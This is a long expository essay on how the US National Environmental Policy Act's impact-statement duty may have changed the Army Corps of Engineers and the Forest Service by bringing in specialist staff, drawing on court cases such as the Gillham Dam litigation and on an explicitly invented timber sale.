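# Internal advocates and agency learning under impact assessment mandates

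## How a duty to write assessments could change an agency

An impact assessment is a study of the harm that a project or system may do, which an organization must complete before it makes a decision. The best-known duty to write them comes from the US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since January 1970, which requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of their actions. Agencies may have to hire specialists, such as ecologists, to write these studies. Some of the people hired become internal advocates, who press from within the agency for the value that the assessment is meant to protect. A line of scholarship going back to the 1980s holds that these advocates changed some agencies more than the assessments themselves did, provided that outsiders were able to sue.

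If that is right, the result was agency learning, meaning a lasting change in what an organization knows, values or routinely does, rather than a change in one dam or one timber sale. Scholars have since applied the argument to privacy reviews and to AI systems. For AI, the internal advocates would be the staff who test models for dangerous behaviour. But the argument began with NEPA and depends on some features peculiar to that law.

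### What the Act requires

Before NEPA, federal agencies commonly argued that their own statutes gave them no authority to weigh environmental harm. Caldwell (1979), in *Is NEPA Inherently Self-Defeating?*, cites a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court let the Atomic Energy Commission consider only radiation hazards, and ignore thermal pollution, when it approved a reactor. Lynton Caldwell, a political scientist, had advised the Senate committee on drafting the Act, so he knew the subject well but was not a neutral source.

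Senator Henry Jackson's original bill declared a national policy of harmony between people and their environment, a policy that no court could have enforced. According to James Skillen's *NEPA at 50* (2019), Jackson amended the bill late in the process to add a procedure that courts could enforce. That amendment became section 102, which contains nearly everything people now mean by "NEPA."

Section 102, in the U.S. Code (2015) version that predates Congress's 2023 amendments to the Act, requires agencies to use "a systematic, interdisciplinary approach" that brings the natural sciences, the social sciences and the "environmental design arts" into planning. For every major action that would significantly affect the environment, the responsible official must write a detailed statement. The statement must cover the environmental impact, unavoidable adverse effects, alternatives, the relation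 between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any irreversible commitment of resources. The official must first consult federal agencies with relevant expertise, and must make the statement and their comments available to the President, the public and the Council on Environmental Quality, which the Act created.

The detailed statement soon became known as the environmental impact statement (EIS). The statute has only a couple of pages on how to produce one, and courts and the Council supplied the rest. In the process that Skillen describes, an agency often starts with a shorter environmental assessment. If officials conclude that the project will do no significant harm, they publish that finding and stop. Otherwise they invite the public to help set the scope of a full EIS, publish a draft, take comments for at least 45 days, answer every substantive comment in a final version,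 wait at least another 30 days, and record a decision. Some classes of action, called categorical exclusions, need no assessment because the agency has declared them too minor.

Section 102 of NEPA does not mention hiring, and the Supreme Court remarked in 1983 that the Act "does not require agencies to adopt any particular internal decisionmaking structure". An agency could in principle meet the whole duty with consultants. Any effect the Act had on staffing was a by-product of the requirement to write assessments.

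### What courts check

A federal appeals court in Washington set out the basic distinction in 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant. It held that the Act's broad environmental goals left agencies discretion, but that the duty to write the statement was strict. A law review article of the time, *Substance and Procedure in the Construction of the National Environmental Policy Act*, found that within three years of the Act's passage courts generally agreed that its duties were procedural. Courts still differed on whether to review the merits of an agency's decision. Caldwell lists several appeals courts that were willing in the early 1970s to review the merits for serious neglect of the Act's goals, and a couple that were not.

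The Supreme Court had closed off most of that room by 1980, and its decision in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) shows most plainly where the law settled. The Forest Service wanted to permit a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a 6,000-foot mountain in a national forest in Washington State. Its EIS ran to almost 150 pages, with twelve appendices, and compared five levels of development, from none to sixteen lifts and 10,500 skiers at a time. It considered 75 wildlife species and predicted that the populations of 31 would fall within a decade. Four organizations sued, and an appeals court agreed with them that the Service had to work out measures to limit the damage before it issued the permit.

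The justices reversed unanimously. The Service had to discuss such measures in reasonable detail, but it did not have to adopt any. They wrote that if it had followed the procedure, it could lawfully have approved the resort even if this meant losing the entire mule deer herd. NEPA, they wrote, prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". Other statutes do require agencies to achieve particular results, and the Court gave the Endangered Species Act as an example.

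A plaintiff who wins a NEPA case gets a better document and some delay. The Court nonetheless thought the procedures "almost certain to affect the agency's substantive decision", because officials would have to consider the consequences and outsiders would read and criticise the draft. The final Sandy Butte statement included critical comments from the state's game department and Friends of the Earth. But Congress passed NEPA partly because it believed agencies did not care much about the environment, and an official who does not care about deer can read an accurate forecast of a project's effects on them and approve it anyway.

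### Taylor's chain

The political scientist Serge Taylor explained how such a duty could change an agency in *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), a study of the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service. Eric Biber, a specialist in public lands law, restated the core of Taylor's explanation in *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (Legal Planet, March 2025). Biber credits the finding to "one scholar", almost certainly Taylor, since he refers to the same two agencies.

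The argument is that a duty to write assessments creates jobs for people whose training and values differ from those of the engineers or foresters already at the agency. Managers need what these people know, and the risk of a lawsuit makes managers listen to them. Projects change, and after enough projects the agency's habits change as well. Each step could fail even if the others held.

The Trans-Alaska Pipeline shows how much work the duty could create once courts enforced it. According to Skillen, the Bureau of Land Management, a large federal landholder, first wrote eight pages on a utility road along the route and concluded it would do no significant harm. Environmental groups sued, a district court stopped the road, and in January 1971 the Bureau produced 246 pages. Lawyers at its parent department thought those were inadequate too. The Bureau eventually produced six volumes and three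 more of appendices, which took 175 person-years and cost $9 million. Opponents still won another injunction before Congress exempted the pipeline from further review.

New employees need not have done those 175 years of work. The Department of Energy paid contractors an average of $6.6 million per EIS between 2003 and 2012. The median was $1.7 million, so a few very expensive statements raised the average. Skillen worries that outsourcing cuts the work off from the decision. Taylor's argument would fail at its first step if payroll records showed that agencies met the duty by using consultants or giving existing engineers a new title.

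Biber gives the example of an agency of civil engineers that builds dams. To study what a dam does to fish, it has to hire fisheries scientists, who "likely do value fish species highly". That seems a fair guess, though training is a rough proxy for values, and a fisheries scientist who wants a career in a dam-building agency may not be typical of the profession. It would count against Taylor if surveys found that specialists and engineers gave the same answers about trade-offs, or that recruits first differed from the engineers but adopted their view after ten years at the agency. The second pattern would be co-optation, in which an internal advocate comes to serve the organization's existing aims.

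Managers need specialists because the responsible official has to sign a statement that he or she could not have written. Few foresters could forecast the populations of 75 species on one mountain. But specialists' knowledge gives them influence only if it arrives in time. Caldwell cites a 1977 report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, whose title includes the complaint that impact statements "could be more useful if prepared earlier". If agency files showed that specialists usually started after managers had settled the design, their knowledge would have served only to describe decisions.

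In this argument, the threat of a lawsuit is the main reason a manager would listen to a staff biologist. A manager can easily overrule the biologist if nobody outside the agency will ever read the file, but once someone can challenge the assessment in court, the biologist's objection becomes a warning about what a judge will read. Outsiders also depend on insiders, because they often learn of a problem from analysis that insiders put on the record. In *The National Environmental Policy Act's First Five Years*, Deutsch counted almost 500 federal cases over that period, so the threat was real.

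A lawsuit under NEPA challenges the impact statement, so for a manager who fears losing in court, lengthening the statement is easier than moving the dam. Bradley Karkkainen, in *Toward a smarter NEPA* (2002), argues that agencies do this, substituting quantity for quality and producing large, costly and uninformative documents. Fear of lawsuits can also lead managers to other responses that don't involve taking a biologist's advice. The Forest Service complained in a 2002 report, which Skillen quotes, that its line officers (the managers, such as district rangers, who make the decisions that specialists advise on) had to choose between paying for more analysis and withdrawing projects for fear of the courts.

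Lawsuits probably influence projects through delay and bad publicity, which hurt a manager even when the final document is sound. One could test this by comparing offices of the same agency that do and do not face active litigants. Taylor's argument would be weaker if specialists had as much influence in the offices without litigants, or if the offices with litigants wrote longer statements but left their projects unchanged.

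It is hard to establish whether projects changed. In the early 1970s the Corps counted the projects it had dropped, delayed or modified because of NEPA, but an agency under suspicion has reason to report that it has reformed. Caldwell concedes that sceptics may find such testimony self-serving, and answers that a growing number of case studies supports it. Better evidence would compare the design from before the specialists arrived with the one the agency built, and show who asked for each change.

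Changes in habit are even harder to detect, because a manager who behaves well under threat of a lawsuit has not necessarily learned anything. The best evidence comes from cases where the duty has little force, such as projects under a categorical exclusion, regions where litigants have lost interest, and offices that have not replaced a retired ecologist. An agency that still moves the road away from the stream in those cases has learned in the sense that Taylor's argument requires. If it goes back to the old route, the Act was only a constraint, though that may still be worth having.

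### Softening projects to avoid the full statement

Biber, crediting Karkkainen, describes another way a purely procedural duty could change what agencies do, without new staff or new values. A full EIS is slow and expensive, and an agency must write one only if the harm is significant. A manager can therefore avoid it by reducing the harm, for example by rerouting a road, leaving a strip of trees along a river, or promising to replant. The agency then publishes a finding of no significant impact that relies on the promised measures, and saves years.

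Managers have a large incentive to soften a project so that it does not need a full environmental impact statement (EIS). Skillen reports that the nearly 200 statements agencies completed in 2012 took an average of 4.6 years. He also cites a Council on Environmental Quality report that found roughly one hundred short assessments for each full EIS. Agencies produced 2,036 draft and final statements in 1973 and 473 in 2000. Some of that fall occurred because regulations and court decisions made it clearer over the years which actions needed a statement. The figures do not separate the projects that managers softened from those that never needed a statement.

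Avoidance and internal advocacy should produce different patterns of improvement. If avoidance caused the improvements, they would cluster just below the threshold of significance. Exempt projects would improve little, as would projects far above the threshold, which need a full EIS whatever the manager does. The improvements would also stop soon after Congress or the courts raised the threshold. Internal advocates ought to affect large projects too, and their influence should fade slowly, as people retire. In practice the two routes probably overlap, because a manager who wants to stay under the threshold often relies on the staff biologist to judge where it lies, and the biologist may judge cautiously.

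Avoidance can also do harm. Biber notes that an agency may stop doing things that might trigger a full statement, including thinning forests to reduce the risk of fire. The incentive to avoid paperwork applies whether or not a project is good, while a staff ecologist would at least have a view on whether it is.

### Early doubts, and the problem of credit

Within a few years, some scholars doubted that the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) was working. Joseph Sax, a leading scholar of environmental law, published "The (Unhappy) Truth About NEPA" in 1973. Ronald Janis cites it in *The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969*, a law review article from the mid-1970s. He reports the view of a noted scholar, evidently Sax, that the procedural reform was ineffective except in adding to the paperwork behind each approval. Senator Edmund Muskie, one of the Act's sponsors, had expected environmental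 agencies to press the builders of dams and highways through their formal comments. Janis thought that these comments had had little effect and that the agencies had resisted the new duties. He also found that only the Atomic Energy Commission had developed criteria for judging how significant a harm was.

Janis and Sax wrote within about five years of the Act, which is early to look for the slow change that Taylor had in mind. A biologist who joined an agency in 1972 would have been a junior employee then. But their criticism does apply to any version of the argument that relies on documents alone to persuade an agency, and Muskie's hope that other agencies' comments would persuade it also looks weak.

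Sally Fairfax, a scholar of public land policy, made a more damaging case in "A Disaster in the Environmental Movement", published in *Science* in 1978. She thought agencies had begun to widen their sense of environmental responsibility before 1970 and that NEPA cut this short. Caldwell's article replies to her and other critics. He does not always say who made which charge, but two of the charges bear directly on Taylor. One is that agencies put energy into documents when they might have used it to redefine their own job. The other is that the Act assumes a single rational decision-maker who weighs alternatives, which no real bureaucracy has.

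Caldwell's answer to the charge about the single decision-maker is the better of his replies. He says the drafters knew that agencies favour certain clients and that many hands shape any large project. They wrote the interdisciplinary requirement because agencies had habitually left out people who could have balanced the decision. Caldwell, who helped to write the law, thus came close to Taylor's theory five years before Taylor. His account is slightly at odds with Biber, who says that the statute does not spell out the staffing effect. Both can be right, because the statute's words require a mix of disciplines in planning, and expecting the newcomers to argue was a further step.

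Caldwell is less convincing on Fairfax's counterfactual. He points out that before 1970 courts had found only scattered duities to consider the environment. In 1965 an appeals court told the Federal Power Commission to do so, but it relied on one clause of a statute that applied to no other agency. This refutes the claim that judges would have imposed a general duty without NEPA, but it does not show that agencies under public pressure would have gone on ignoring the environment, which is what Fairfax doubted. Caldwell also admitted that nobody had properly studied how far agencies had internalized the Act or how they used their environmental offices. The one careful study, by Richard Andrews, found mixed compliance at two agencies in the early years. In a companion article, *NEPA in Practice*, Andrews (1976) judged the Act "extraordinarily effective" as an administrative reform and much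 less so as a policy mandate. Such an Act could change how agencies are staffed and run without yet changing much of what they build.

Fairfax's objection points to a difficulty with every case study in this literature. NEPA's effects are hard to separate from those of public concern and other environmental laws of the period. Caldwell cites opinion research from 1969 and 1970, including a Gallup survey, as evidence that public concern was broad, if unfocused, before the Act took effect. Congress then passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, the Clean Water Act in 1972, the Endangered Species Act in 1973, and new planning laws for the Forest Service and the Bureau of Land Management in 1976. Several of these laws created work for biologists independently of NEPA. Skillen, who believes that newly hired specialists reshaped the culture of the land agencies, attributes the hiring to NEPA "and later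 statutes". He is surely right, so a rise in the number of ecologists proves little about NEPA by itself.

The date of a change helps somewhat in judging whether NEPA caused it. A change at the Corps of Engineers in 1971 is easier to credit to NEPA than one at the Forest Service in 1978, when managers also had to satisfy an endangered species law and a forest planning law. But dates cannot rule out public opinion as the cause, because it had already shifted. Ruling it out requires comparing agencies, or offices within an agency, that operated in the same years under the same public mood but differed in how many specialists they hired or how often they faced lawsuits.

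## The Army Corps of Engineers after 1970

In 1970, the US Army Corps of Engineers began changing how it planned projects, so later environmental laws cannot explain its first steps. It was an unlikely reformer because Congress had repeatedly given it more to build, as Clark (2007) describes in *River Restoration and Dam Removal in the American West*. The Corps began improving navigation on the Ohio and Mississippi rivers after 1824. In 1936 Congress made it responsible for flood protection on all the nation's rivers, and soon afterwards allowed it to add hydroelectric plants to its flood control dams.

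By the 1880s, Congress routinely told the Corps to survey a river, the Corps recommended a project and estimated its cost, and Congress then authorized and funded it. Barge owners, farm businesses and towns on flood plains lobbied for these projects. Taxpayers across the country paid for each dam, but its benefits went mostly to one area, so members of Congress competed for projects. Army officers headed the Corps's district offices and made the major decisions.

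The Corps had some power to consider other approaches before NEPA. The National Academies note that a 1938 law let the Chief of Engineers propose moving people off flood plains. A 1946 law required the Corps to work with the Fish and Wildlife Service on preventing damage to wildlife. But after NEPA passed, the Corps's Director of Civil Works testified that the agency finally had the authority to spend money and time on environmental protection beyond a few earlier studies. Until then, he said, economic development and the ratio of benefits to costs had decided everything. His testimony suggests that NEPA not only required unwilling officials to consider the environment but also allowed willing ones to do so.

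### Four tests of change

The political scientists Daniel Mazmanian and Jeanne Nienaber studied the Corps's response in *Can Organizations Change?* (1979). According to Clark, they looked for four things: new goals, a reorganization that brought in people with different training and values, changes in what the Corps built or planned, and decisions that outsiders could see and influence.

The Corps did best at setting new goals. The Chief's office announced environmental objectives and told the districts to open their planning to the public. The Corps's rules often came out before the Council on Environmental Quality's and required more. The Corps also publicised its compliance. The U.S. Army (1972) advertised compilations of the Corps's impact statements, which readers could order from the public affairs office. But goals announced by headquarters can have little effect on a district that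 has already built half a dam.

Mazmanian and Nienaber also found that the Corps had hired people without engineering backgrounds and set up an advisory board of planning and environmental professionals. They judged that by 1979 the agency had the organization it needed to take environmental policy into account. They thought hiring mattered because newcomers can legitimately voice ideas that an organization used to regard as unorthodox, an argument close to Taylor's.

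Later work on several agencies supports the finding about staff more firmly than it supports any effect on decisions. Stern and Mortimer (2009), in *Exploring National Environmental Policy Act Processes Across Federal Land Management Agencies*, reviewed the literature and found that scholars widely disputed all but a few of the effects on planning. One exception was that agency staffs had become less uniform in their training. They also interviewed 25 people at four agencies, including the Corps. Some equated the NEPA process with the decision, while others thought the two were entirely separate. The sample is too small to show which view was common at the Corps, but it shows that people doing this work almost forty years after the Act still disagreed about its purpose.

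Mazmanian and Nienaber gave many examples from about 1973 to 1978 of projects that Corps staff had delayed or modified because of NEPA. The Corps also did its first extensive planning for wastewater treatment, and for flood control that combined structures with other measures. Richard Andrews, whose study covered earlier years, was less impressed. The Corps's survey responses for 1971 to 1974 indicated that it had made substantive changes to fewer than one in five of the projects for which it had written impact statements. It rarely considered restoring wetlands or removing houses from flood plains, although it had been able to propose removing houses since 1938.

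The two findings are compatible. Mazmanian and Nienaber's examples show that change happened, and Andrews's figure gives an idea of how often. His figure may be too high, since the Corps supplied it. But many of the projects it covered must have been designed years before any ecologist arrived, and later projects may have changed more. Andrews also thought that writing the statements, though many were superficial, forced the whole organization to learn, because staff had to consider environmental questions alongside decisions about programmes.

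Public participation was the area in which the Corps stopped changing soonest. In 1970 it had begun "open planning", inviting environmentalists and other members of the public into discussions that it had previously held with a project's economic and political beneficiaries. By 1975 it was studying the results in some depth, and a report for its research institute (Hanchey 1975) drew on an evaluation of public participation programmes in fifteen districts. But the Corps had hoped that participation would produce agreement and so speed up authorization by Congress, and its enthusiasm weakened when it found that participants could still oppose its projects. Its formal requirements for participation remained modest. Mazmanian and Nienaber concluded that the Corps would not adopt open planning generally without renewed outside pressure like that of the late 1960s and early 1970s.

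District managers still had wide discretion a generation later. Holmes, in *Translating Goals to Practice*, examined 32 impact statements that four Corps districts completed between 1997 and 2003. She identified fifteen ways staff involved the public, from newspaper notices to advisory groups, and found that managers generally did not match these methods to their goals. A manager who wanted to incorporate the public's values might therefore use much the same methods as one who only wanted to inform people. By then the Corps routinely involved the public but had not committed to sharing decisions.

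### Where the specialists sat

Taylor traced much of the pressure on the Corps to public review of the impact statement. In Clark's summary, engineers who know that outsiders will criticise a draft have reason to anticipate the objections and improve the design before releasing it. An environmental specialist would therefore have the most influence before the district published its plan and promised it to a local sponsor.

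Whether specialists were involved early depended partly on which unit the district put them in. Jenkins and Ortolano (1978), in *Environmental Specialists in Water Agencies*, compared arrangements using data from several Corps districts and a California water agency. They distinguished five jobs for specialists: planning, design, monitoring, writing reports and reviewing them. A separate environmental unit had significant advantages for writing and reviewing reports, but its members had less influence on planning and decisions. Specialists inside the planning, design or maintenance units could coordinate with the engineers more easily.

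This complicates Taylor's argument, because a manager worried about losing in court has reason to choose the arrangement that produces the best reports, even though it gives specialists less influence over the project. A district could respond to litigation by hiring biologists and still exclude them from early decisions, such as whether and where to build a dam.

The officers' authority also limited what specialists could do. In *Water Resources People and Issues*, the Corps's oral history series, one interviewee called it unfortunate that commissioned officers made all the major decisions, and said this structure made the Corps "very, very slow to change but capable of changing". He thought this was as true when he spoke as in the 1930s. This is one person's impression, but it fits the evidence that the Corps added specialists without giving them the power to make decisions.

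### Gillham Dam

Gillham Dam, on the Cossatot River in south-west Arkansas, shows what a lawsuit could force the Corps to do. Congress authorized the project in 1958, mainly for flood control, and the Corps started work in 1963. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Developments Under the National Environmental Policy Act (II)* (1971), the Corps had spent about $9.5 million of an estimated $14.8 million before opponents sued in October 1970. It had not yet begun the embankment across the river. The plaintiffs were the Environmental Defense Fund, three Arkansas conservation groups and two state residents. They wanted to save one of the few free-flowing rivers left in the area.

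The Corps filed a twelve-page impact statement four days after the lawsuit began. Staff had worked on it since July without gathering any new information. Corps witnesses acknowledged that they had "recast" what was already in their files, which they considered the only practical approach for a project about two-thirds complete. In January 1971 the Corps filed an essentially unchanged update, even though the plaintiffs' experts had by then explained their objections in court.

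In February, Eisele (1971), the district judge in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Corps of Eng. of US Army*, stopped the dam until the Corps complied with NEPA. The first of the ten failings he listed was that the Corps had not used a systematic, interdisciplinary approach. A few months later another federal court stopped the Corps's Cooper Dam in Texas, partly for the same reason (*Texas Committee on Natural Resources v. Resor*, Environmental Law Reporter, 1971). These rulings gave managers a direct reason to find people who were not engineers.

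The testimony before Eisele shows how much such people might have caught. An ichthyologist said that any serious study should start with a complete inventory of the river's fish, which might take six months to a year, but nobody had made one. The Corps claimed that the dam would improve the water quality of a river that was already very clean. It reasoned that the dam would attract industry, which would pollute the river, and that the Corps could then release stored water to dilute the pollution. Eisele found this circular, though "not without merit", and said the Corps should also count the loss of the natural river.

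The economics were doubtful as well. The Corps estimated $2.20 of benefits for every dollar of costs. Most of a dam's costs come early and its benefits arrive over decades, so the ratio depends heavily on the interest rate used to discount those benefits. The Corps had used 2⅝ per cent, the rate in force when it planned the project in 1957–58, and assumed that the dam would last 100 years. By the time of the trial, the recommended rate for new projects was 5¼ per cent and the standard life was 50 years. The plaintiffs calculated that, at the newer rate, the costs would exceed the benefits if the free-flowing river was valued at more than $5.5 million.

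In January 1972 the Corps produced a new statement of about 200 pages, with six appendices totalling more than a thousand pages. It cost about $250,000, under 2 per cent of the project's estimated cost. Eleven federal agencies and four state agencies had responded to drafts, and about 261 people had attended two public hearings. The appendices covered archaeology, botany, zoology and hydrology, among other subjects, and gave the qualifications of the "Interdisciplinary Personnel" who had contributed. Judge Eisele (1972), in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Corps of Engineers*, did not record whether these people were Corps employees or consultants, a distinction that matters a good deal to Taylor's argument.

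The Corps reported one significant change to the dam itself, a higher intake for low flows that would give operators more control over the quality of the water they released. It considered abandoning the project and preserving the Cossatot as a scenic river, but decided against both. Its staff still lacked some expertise. They had decided which river levels suited canoeists without consulting an expert canoeist, and an expert canoeist testified that their range was much too wide.

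Eisele thought the statement was less objective than one a disinterested person would have written, and he warned that officials might have to search the back pages and appendices to understand the opponents' case. But he found that the Corps had acted in good faith, and he lifted the injunction in May 1972. He wrote that the plaintiffs' only remaining chance was to persuade the officials who made the decision.

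The plaintiffs appealed, alleging that the colonel in charge of the statement had assured a local chamber of commerce that the Corps would build the dam. Judge Matthes wrote for the appeals court in November that NEPA assumes an agency will be biased towards its own projects, and requires good faith rather than an open mind. Unlike Eisele, he held that courts could review the merits of an agency's decision, but he upheld the decision to build. A narrow view of NEPA therefore cannot fully explain why the dam survived.

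The assessment of Gillham Dam produced a far better account of the river, a year's delay and a new intake. The project was hard to change because the Corps had already spent most of the money and people living near the river overwhelmingly wanted flood protection. Any specialists who worked on the second statement arrived thirteen years after Congress had authorized the dam. The result supports the view that specialists who come late mostly describe a decision that has already been made. It is weak evidence about projects that the Corps designed with specialists present from the start.

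The Tennessee-Tombigbee Waterway, a navigation route through Mississippi and Alabama, shows that heavy prior spending was not the only obstacle. Congress authorized it in 1946 but, according to Judge Keady, began funding it only in 1971, the year opponents sued. Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Corps of Eng'rs* (1971) reports that the general plan in the Corps's 1971 impact statement was identical to one the agency had approved in 1962. An appeals court still ruled that the Corps had fully complied with NEPA.

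The plaintiffs challenged the Corps's later design changes, including one that widened the channel to 300 feet. Environmental Law Reporter's *Environmental Defense Fund v. Alexander* (1979) reports that a judge ruled in 1979 that they had waited too long. By then the waterway was 29 per cent complete and the government had allocated more than $600 million. The original assessment gave opponents little power over changes the Corps made for its own reasons.

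### Environmental work as a new mission

Sceptics have a simpler explanation for the change at the Corps. By 1970 it was running short of dams to build, so it had good reason to look for other work. Clark dates the end of the great period of dam building to the mid-1960s and notes that Congress has authorized no new large federal dam since 1968. Both dates come before NEPA, so the Act cannot have caused that decline.

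The Corps had taken on new missions before, expanding from navigation to flood control, hydroelectric power and recreation. It had also competed with the Bureau of Reclamation, the other main federal builder of dams, for projects that kept its budget up. Clark draws on the political scientists Jeanne Clarke and Daniel McCool, who describe the Corps as an agency that seldom refuses a chance to expand. After NEPA, it asked Congress for money and staff to carry out its new duties. From 1972 it issued permits for dumping dredged or fill material into the nation's waters, which gave it a role in protecting wetlands. In the mid-1970s it set up an environmental research laboratory.

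President Carter's attempted reforms in the late 1970s offer a rough test of the Corps's motives. Clarke and McCool say the Corps promptly took on his proposals for more environmental protection, dam safety and water conservation, which added to its responsibilities. Two other proposals threatened it, but Carter failed to get either adopted. One would have made local beneficiaries pay part of a project's cost, and the other would have moved the Corps into a new department under closer presidential control. The Corps's readiness to accept environmental work is therefore weak evidence that its values had changed, because the work required little sacrifice and brought in money.

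Whether this counts as agency learning depends on what the Corps was supposed to learn. A district could learn even if it hired an ecologist only to win a bigger budget, because the ecologist could tell the engineers things they did not know. But an agency can become very good at restoring wetlands without becoming more willing to drop a bad dam. The best tests of Taylor's argument are cases in which environmental advice would have shrunk or stopped a project, and the Corps has a poor record in those cases.

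In 1986, sixteen years after NEPA took effect, Congress still thought it necessary to require the Corps to make up for damage to fish and wildlife during construction rather than afterwards. The same law made local sponsors pay 25 to 100 per cent of a project's cost, which gave them a reason to reject wasteful projects, whatever the specialists advised. In 2000 the Army's Inspector General, investigating pressure on Corps economists to alter figures for a $1.2 billion lock expansion on the Upper Mississippi, found an institutional bias towards building the largest projects possible. In 2009, almost two years after a law required independent review of Corps projects and repair of the damage they caused, members of Congress complained that the Corps had made little progress on either. Legal Planet's *Can You Teach an Old Corps New Tricks?* (2009) quotes their letter.

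Corps leaders did not always defend this record. General Robert Flowers, then Chief of Engineers, told a Senate committee in 2002 that the Corps frequently chose "the economic solution over the environmental, when we can actually have both". The National Academies quote his explanation that existing laws drove the Corps towards narrow projects with local sponsors who shared the cost of the study. Flowers had an interest in blaming the law, but his explanation had some merit. The Corps still depended on Congress and local sponsors for its work, and their requests did not change when it hired biologists.

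The best evidence that the Corps did change is Elk Creek Dam in Oregon. The Corps stopped building it when it was about a third complete and 83 feet high. By the time of Clark's study, the Corps had been asking Congress for more than a decade to fund the removal of part of the dam, which would open 55 miles of habitat to threatened coho salmon. The Corps of the 1950s probably would not have done that. But the unfinished dam provided no benefits and cost about $300,000 a year to maintain, and cutting a notch in it would give the Corps another construction project. The salmon's legal status may have mattered as much as anything the Corps had learned from writing impact statements.

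William Lowry, a political scientist who studied dam removal, found in 2003 that some Corps offices pursued the agency's traditional goals while others had adopted new ones. Clark shares his doubts about how far the agency as a whole had changed. The differences between offices would support Taylor if those with new goals had also hired more specialists, brought them in earlier or faced more lawsuits, and would support the sceptics if those offices had simply had more restoration work to compete for.

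## New specialists and interdisciplinary teams in the Forest Service

Foresters ran the US Forest Service much as engineers ran the Corps. According to *Observations on the Transformation of the Forest Service* (Ackerman 1990), foresters made up a majority of its professional employees until about 1970. Stark Ackerman, a lawyer with a forestry degree, had worked for ten years in the Service's national and regional offices. He knew how its managers thought, but his article relies on his own experience and conversations with colleagues, and gives few figures.

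The Service had worked hard to make its people think alike. According to *Changing Social and Legal Forces Affecting the Management of National Forests* (Apple, 1997), Gifford Pinchot, its first chief, chose recruits carefully and wrote that his 350 foresters were so few that they should "stand closely together". In *The Forest Ranger* (1960), Herbert Kaufman examined why rangers scattered over remote districts made such similar decisions. He found that the Service recruited people to a standard pattern, promoted them from within and moved them often, so that the agency became the one constant in their lives. Rangers felt they had a good deal of discretion, and they generally used it in ways their superiors approved of.

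The Service's line officers are the district rangers (who each manage one part of a national forest), forest supervisors, regional foresters and the chief, along with their deputies. All other employees are staff. Apple cites a mid-1990s study in which only one employee in 35 held a line post, and notes that line officers had usually served longer than staff and were more likely to have studied forestry. A wildlife biologist who joined in 1975 could therefore expect to spend most of a career advising foresters.

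The Service had begun to respond to public opinion before NEPA. In 1960 it promoted a law directing it to manage the forests for several uses, partly to answer critics who thought it cared only about timber. The law lists those uses in alphabetical order. Ackerman recounts that the Service changed "recreation" to "outdoor recreation" and "fish and wildlife" to "wildlife and fish" so that recreation would come first. The story, from a book that Sally Fairfax co-wrote, fits her view that agencies were widening their concerns before 1970, though it also shows that an agency could make such a gesture while giving up little.

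Ackerman thought this history made the Service more ready than most agencies to accept NEPA. Its managers were more willing to change their own procedures than to let the public take part in decisions they had long made almost unchallenged.

### Who joined

By 1990 the Service's professionals included wildlife biologists, engineers, landscape architects, sociologists, geologists, archaeologists, rangeland specialists and a few lawyers. Ackerman attributes this expansion to NEPA, the National Forest Management Act of 1976 and the threat of legal challenge. Apple, drawing on the forestry researcher J. J. Kennedy, writes that the Service's leaders hired wildlife and fisheries biologists because NEPA largely forced them to, not because they thought it a good idea.

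Brown and Harris (1992) note in *The United States Forest Service* that a court had also ordered the Service to diversify its workforce, and that the resulting programme brought in women, members of minorities and people from other resource professions. A biologist hired in the 1980s might therefore have been hired because of an impact statement, a forest plan or a discrimination case.

Foresters remained dominant in the Forest Service despite the arrival of new specialists. Thomas and Mohai studied a complete census of Service personnel from 1983 to 1992 to see how far the workforce had changed. Mohai (1995) introduced the symposium that included their study with *The Forest Service Since the National Forest Management Act*, in which he still wrote of "the continued dominance of the agency by white male foresters". Line posts also changed slowly. Brown and Harris reported that foresters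 still held most of the district ranger and forest supervisor positions. Two years later, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported that biologists and recreation specialists had become common among district rangers, who had once been almost all foresters and engineers. Both accounts can be right, since foresters could have gone from holding nearly all the posts to holding a clear majority.

The teams that wrote the assessments changed more than the line officers did. Cerveny, Blahna and colleagues (2011), in *Forest Service interdisciplinary teams*, found that teams on recreation projects were large and drew on many fields. They thought specialists might be replacing people with general training in natural resources, and linked this to twenty years of changes in hiring. Social scientists still had a modest role, although many disputes over recreation are about how people use a forest.

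### An illustrative timber sale

The sale described here is an invented example of how specialists can affect a project. The main roles come from Martin (2012), *Risk Management in United States Forest Service National Environmental Policy Act Planning*, which draws on a review of 21 assessment documents and interviews with staff on five projects.

A district ranger has a timber target, the amount of wood the district should sell that year, and part of the district's budget depends on meeting it. A silviculturist, who specializes in growing and harvesting trees, proposes to cut 300 acres on a slope above a trout stream and to build two miles of road to reach them. The ranger appoints a team made up of the silviculturist, a wildlife biologist, a fisheries biologist, a hydrologist, a road engineer, an archaeologist and a leader. The leader organizes the work and reports to the ranger but cannot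 give the others orders.

The Service asks neighbours, the local mill and an environmental group what the study should cover, while the team visits the site. The wildlife biologist finds a hawk's nest in the middle of the proposed cut. The hydrologist reports that the road would cross loose soil and wash silt into the stream, and the fisheries biologist explains how silt harms trout eggs. The engineer thinks that larger culverts would solve most of the problem but would cost more. The silviculturist points out that many of the trees around the nest are diseased and will be worth little in five years.

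The team agrees to compare the original proposal with no cut at all and with a smaller cut that would use only the existing road and leave the trees around the nest. Each specialist writes a report on how all three options would affect his or her subject, and the leader combines the reports into a short environmental assessment. The hardest argument is over the biologist's sentence saying that the original proposal would probably drive the hawks away. The leader would prefer "may disturb", because a prediction of significant harm would require the ranger to produce a full impact statement and could delay the sale by years. The biologist has the most influence at this point and is also under the most pressure.

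The ranger then decides, and need not choose the alternative the team prefers. The mill and the forest supervisor want the larger sale. The environmental group can appeal to a higher official in the Service and then sue, quoting the biologist's report. The ranger picks the smaller sale, which falls a third short of the target, and signs a finding of no significant impact.

A reader of the final document alone would not know why the road was dropped. The ranger may have accepted the hydrologist's argument, feared an appeal or lacked the money for culverts. If the silviculturist and the ranger have learned about silt, they will avoid loose soil in their next proposal before a hydrologist sees it. But the file for that sale would not show what they had learned, because an assessment describes only the harm that a proposal would cause.

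### Analysis without integration

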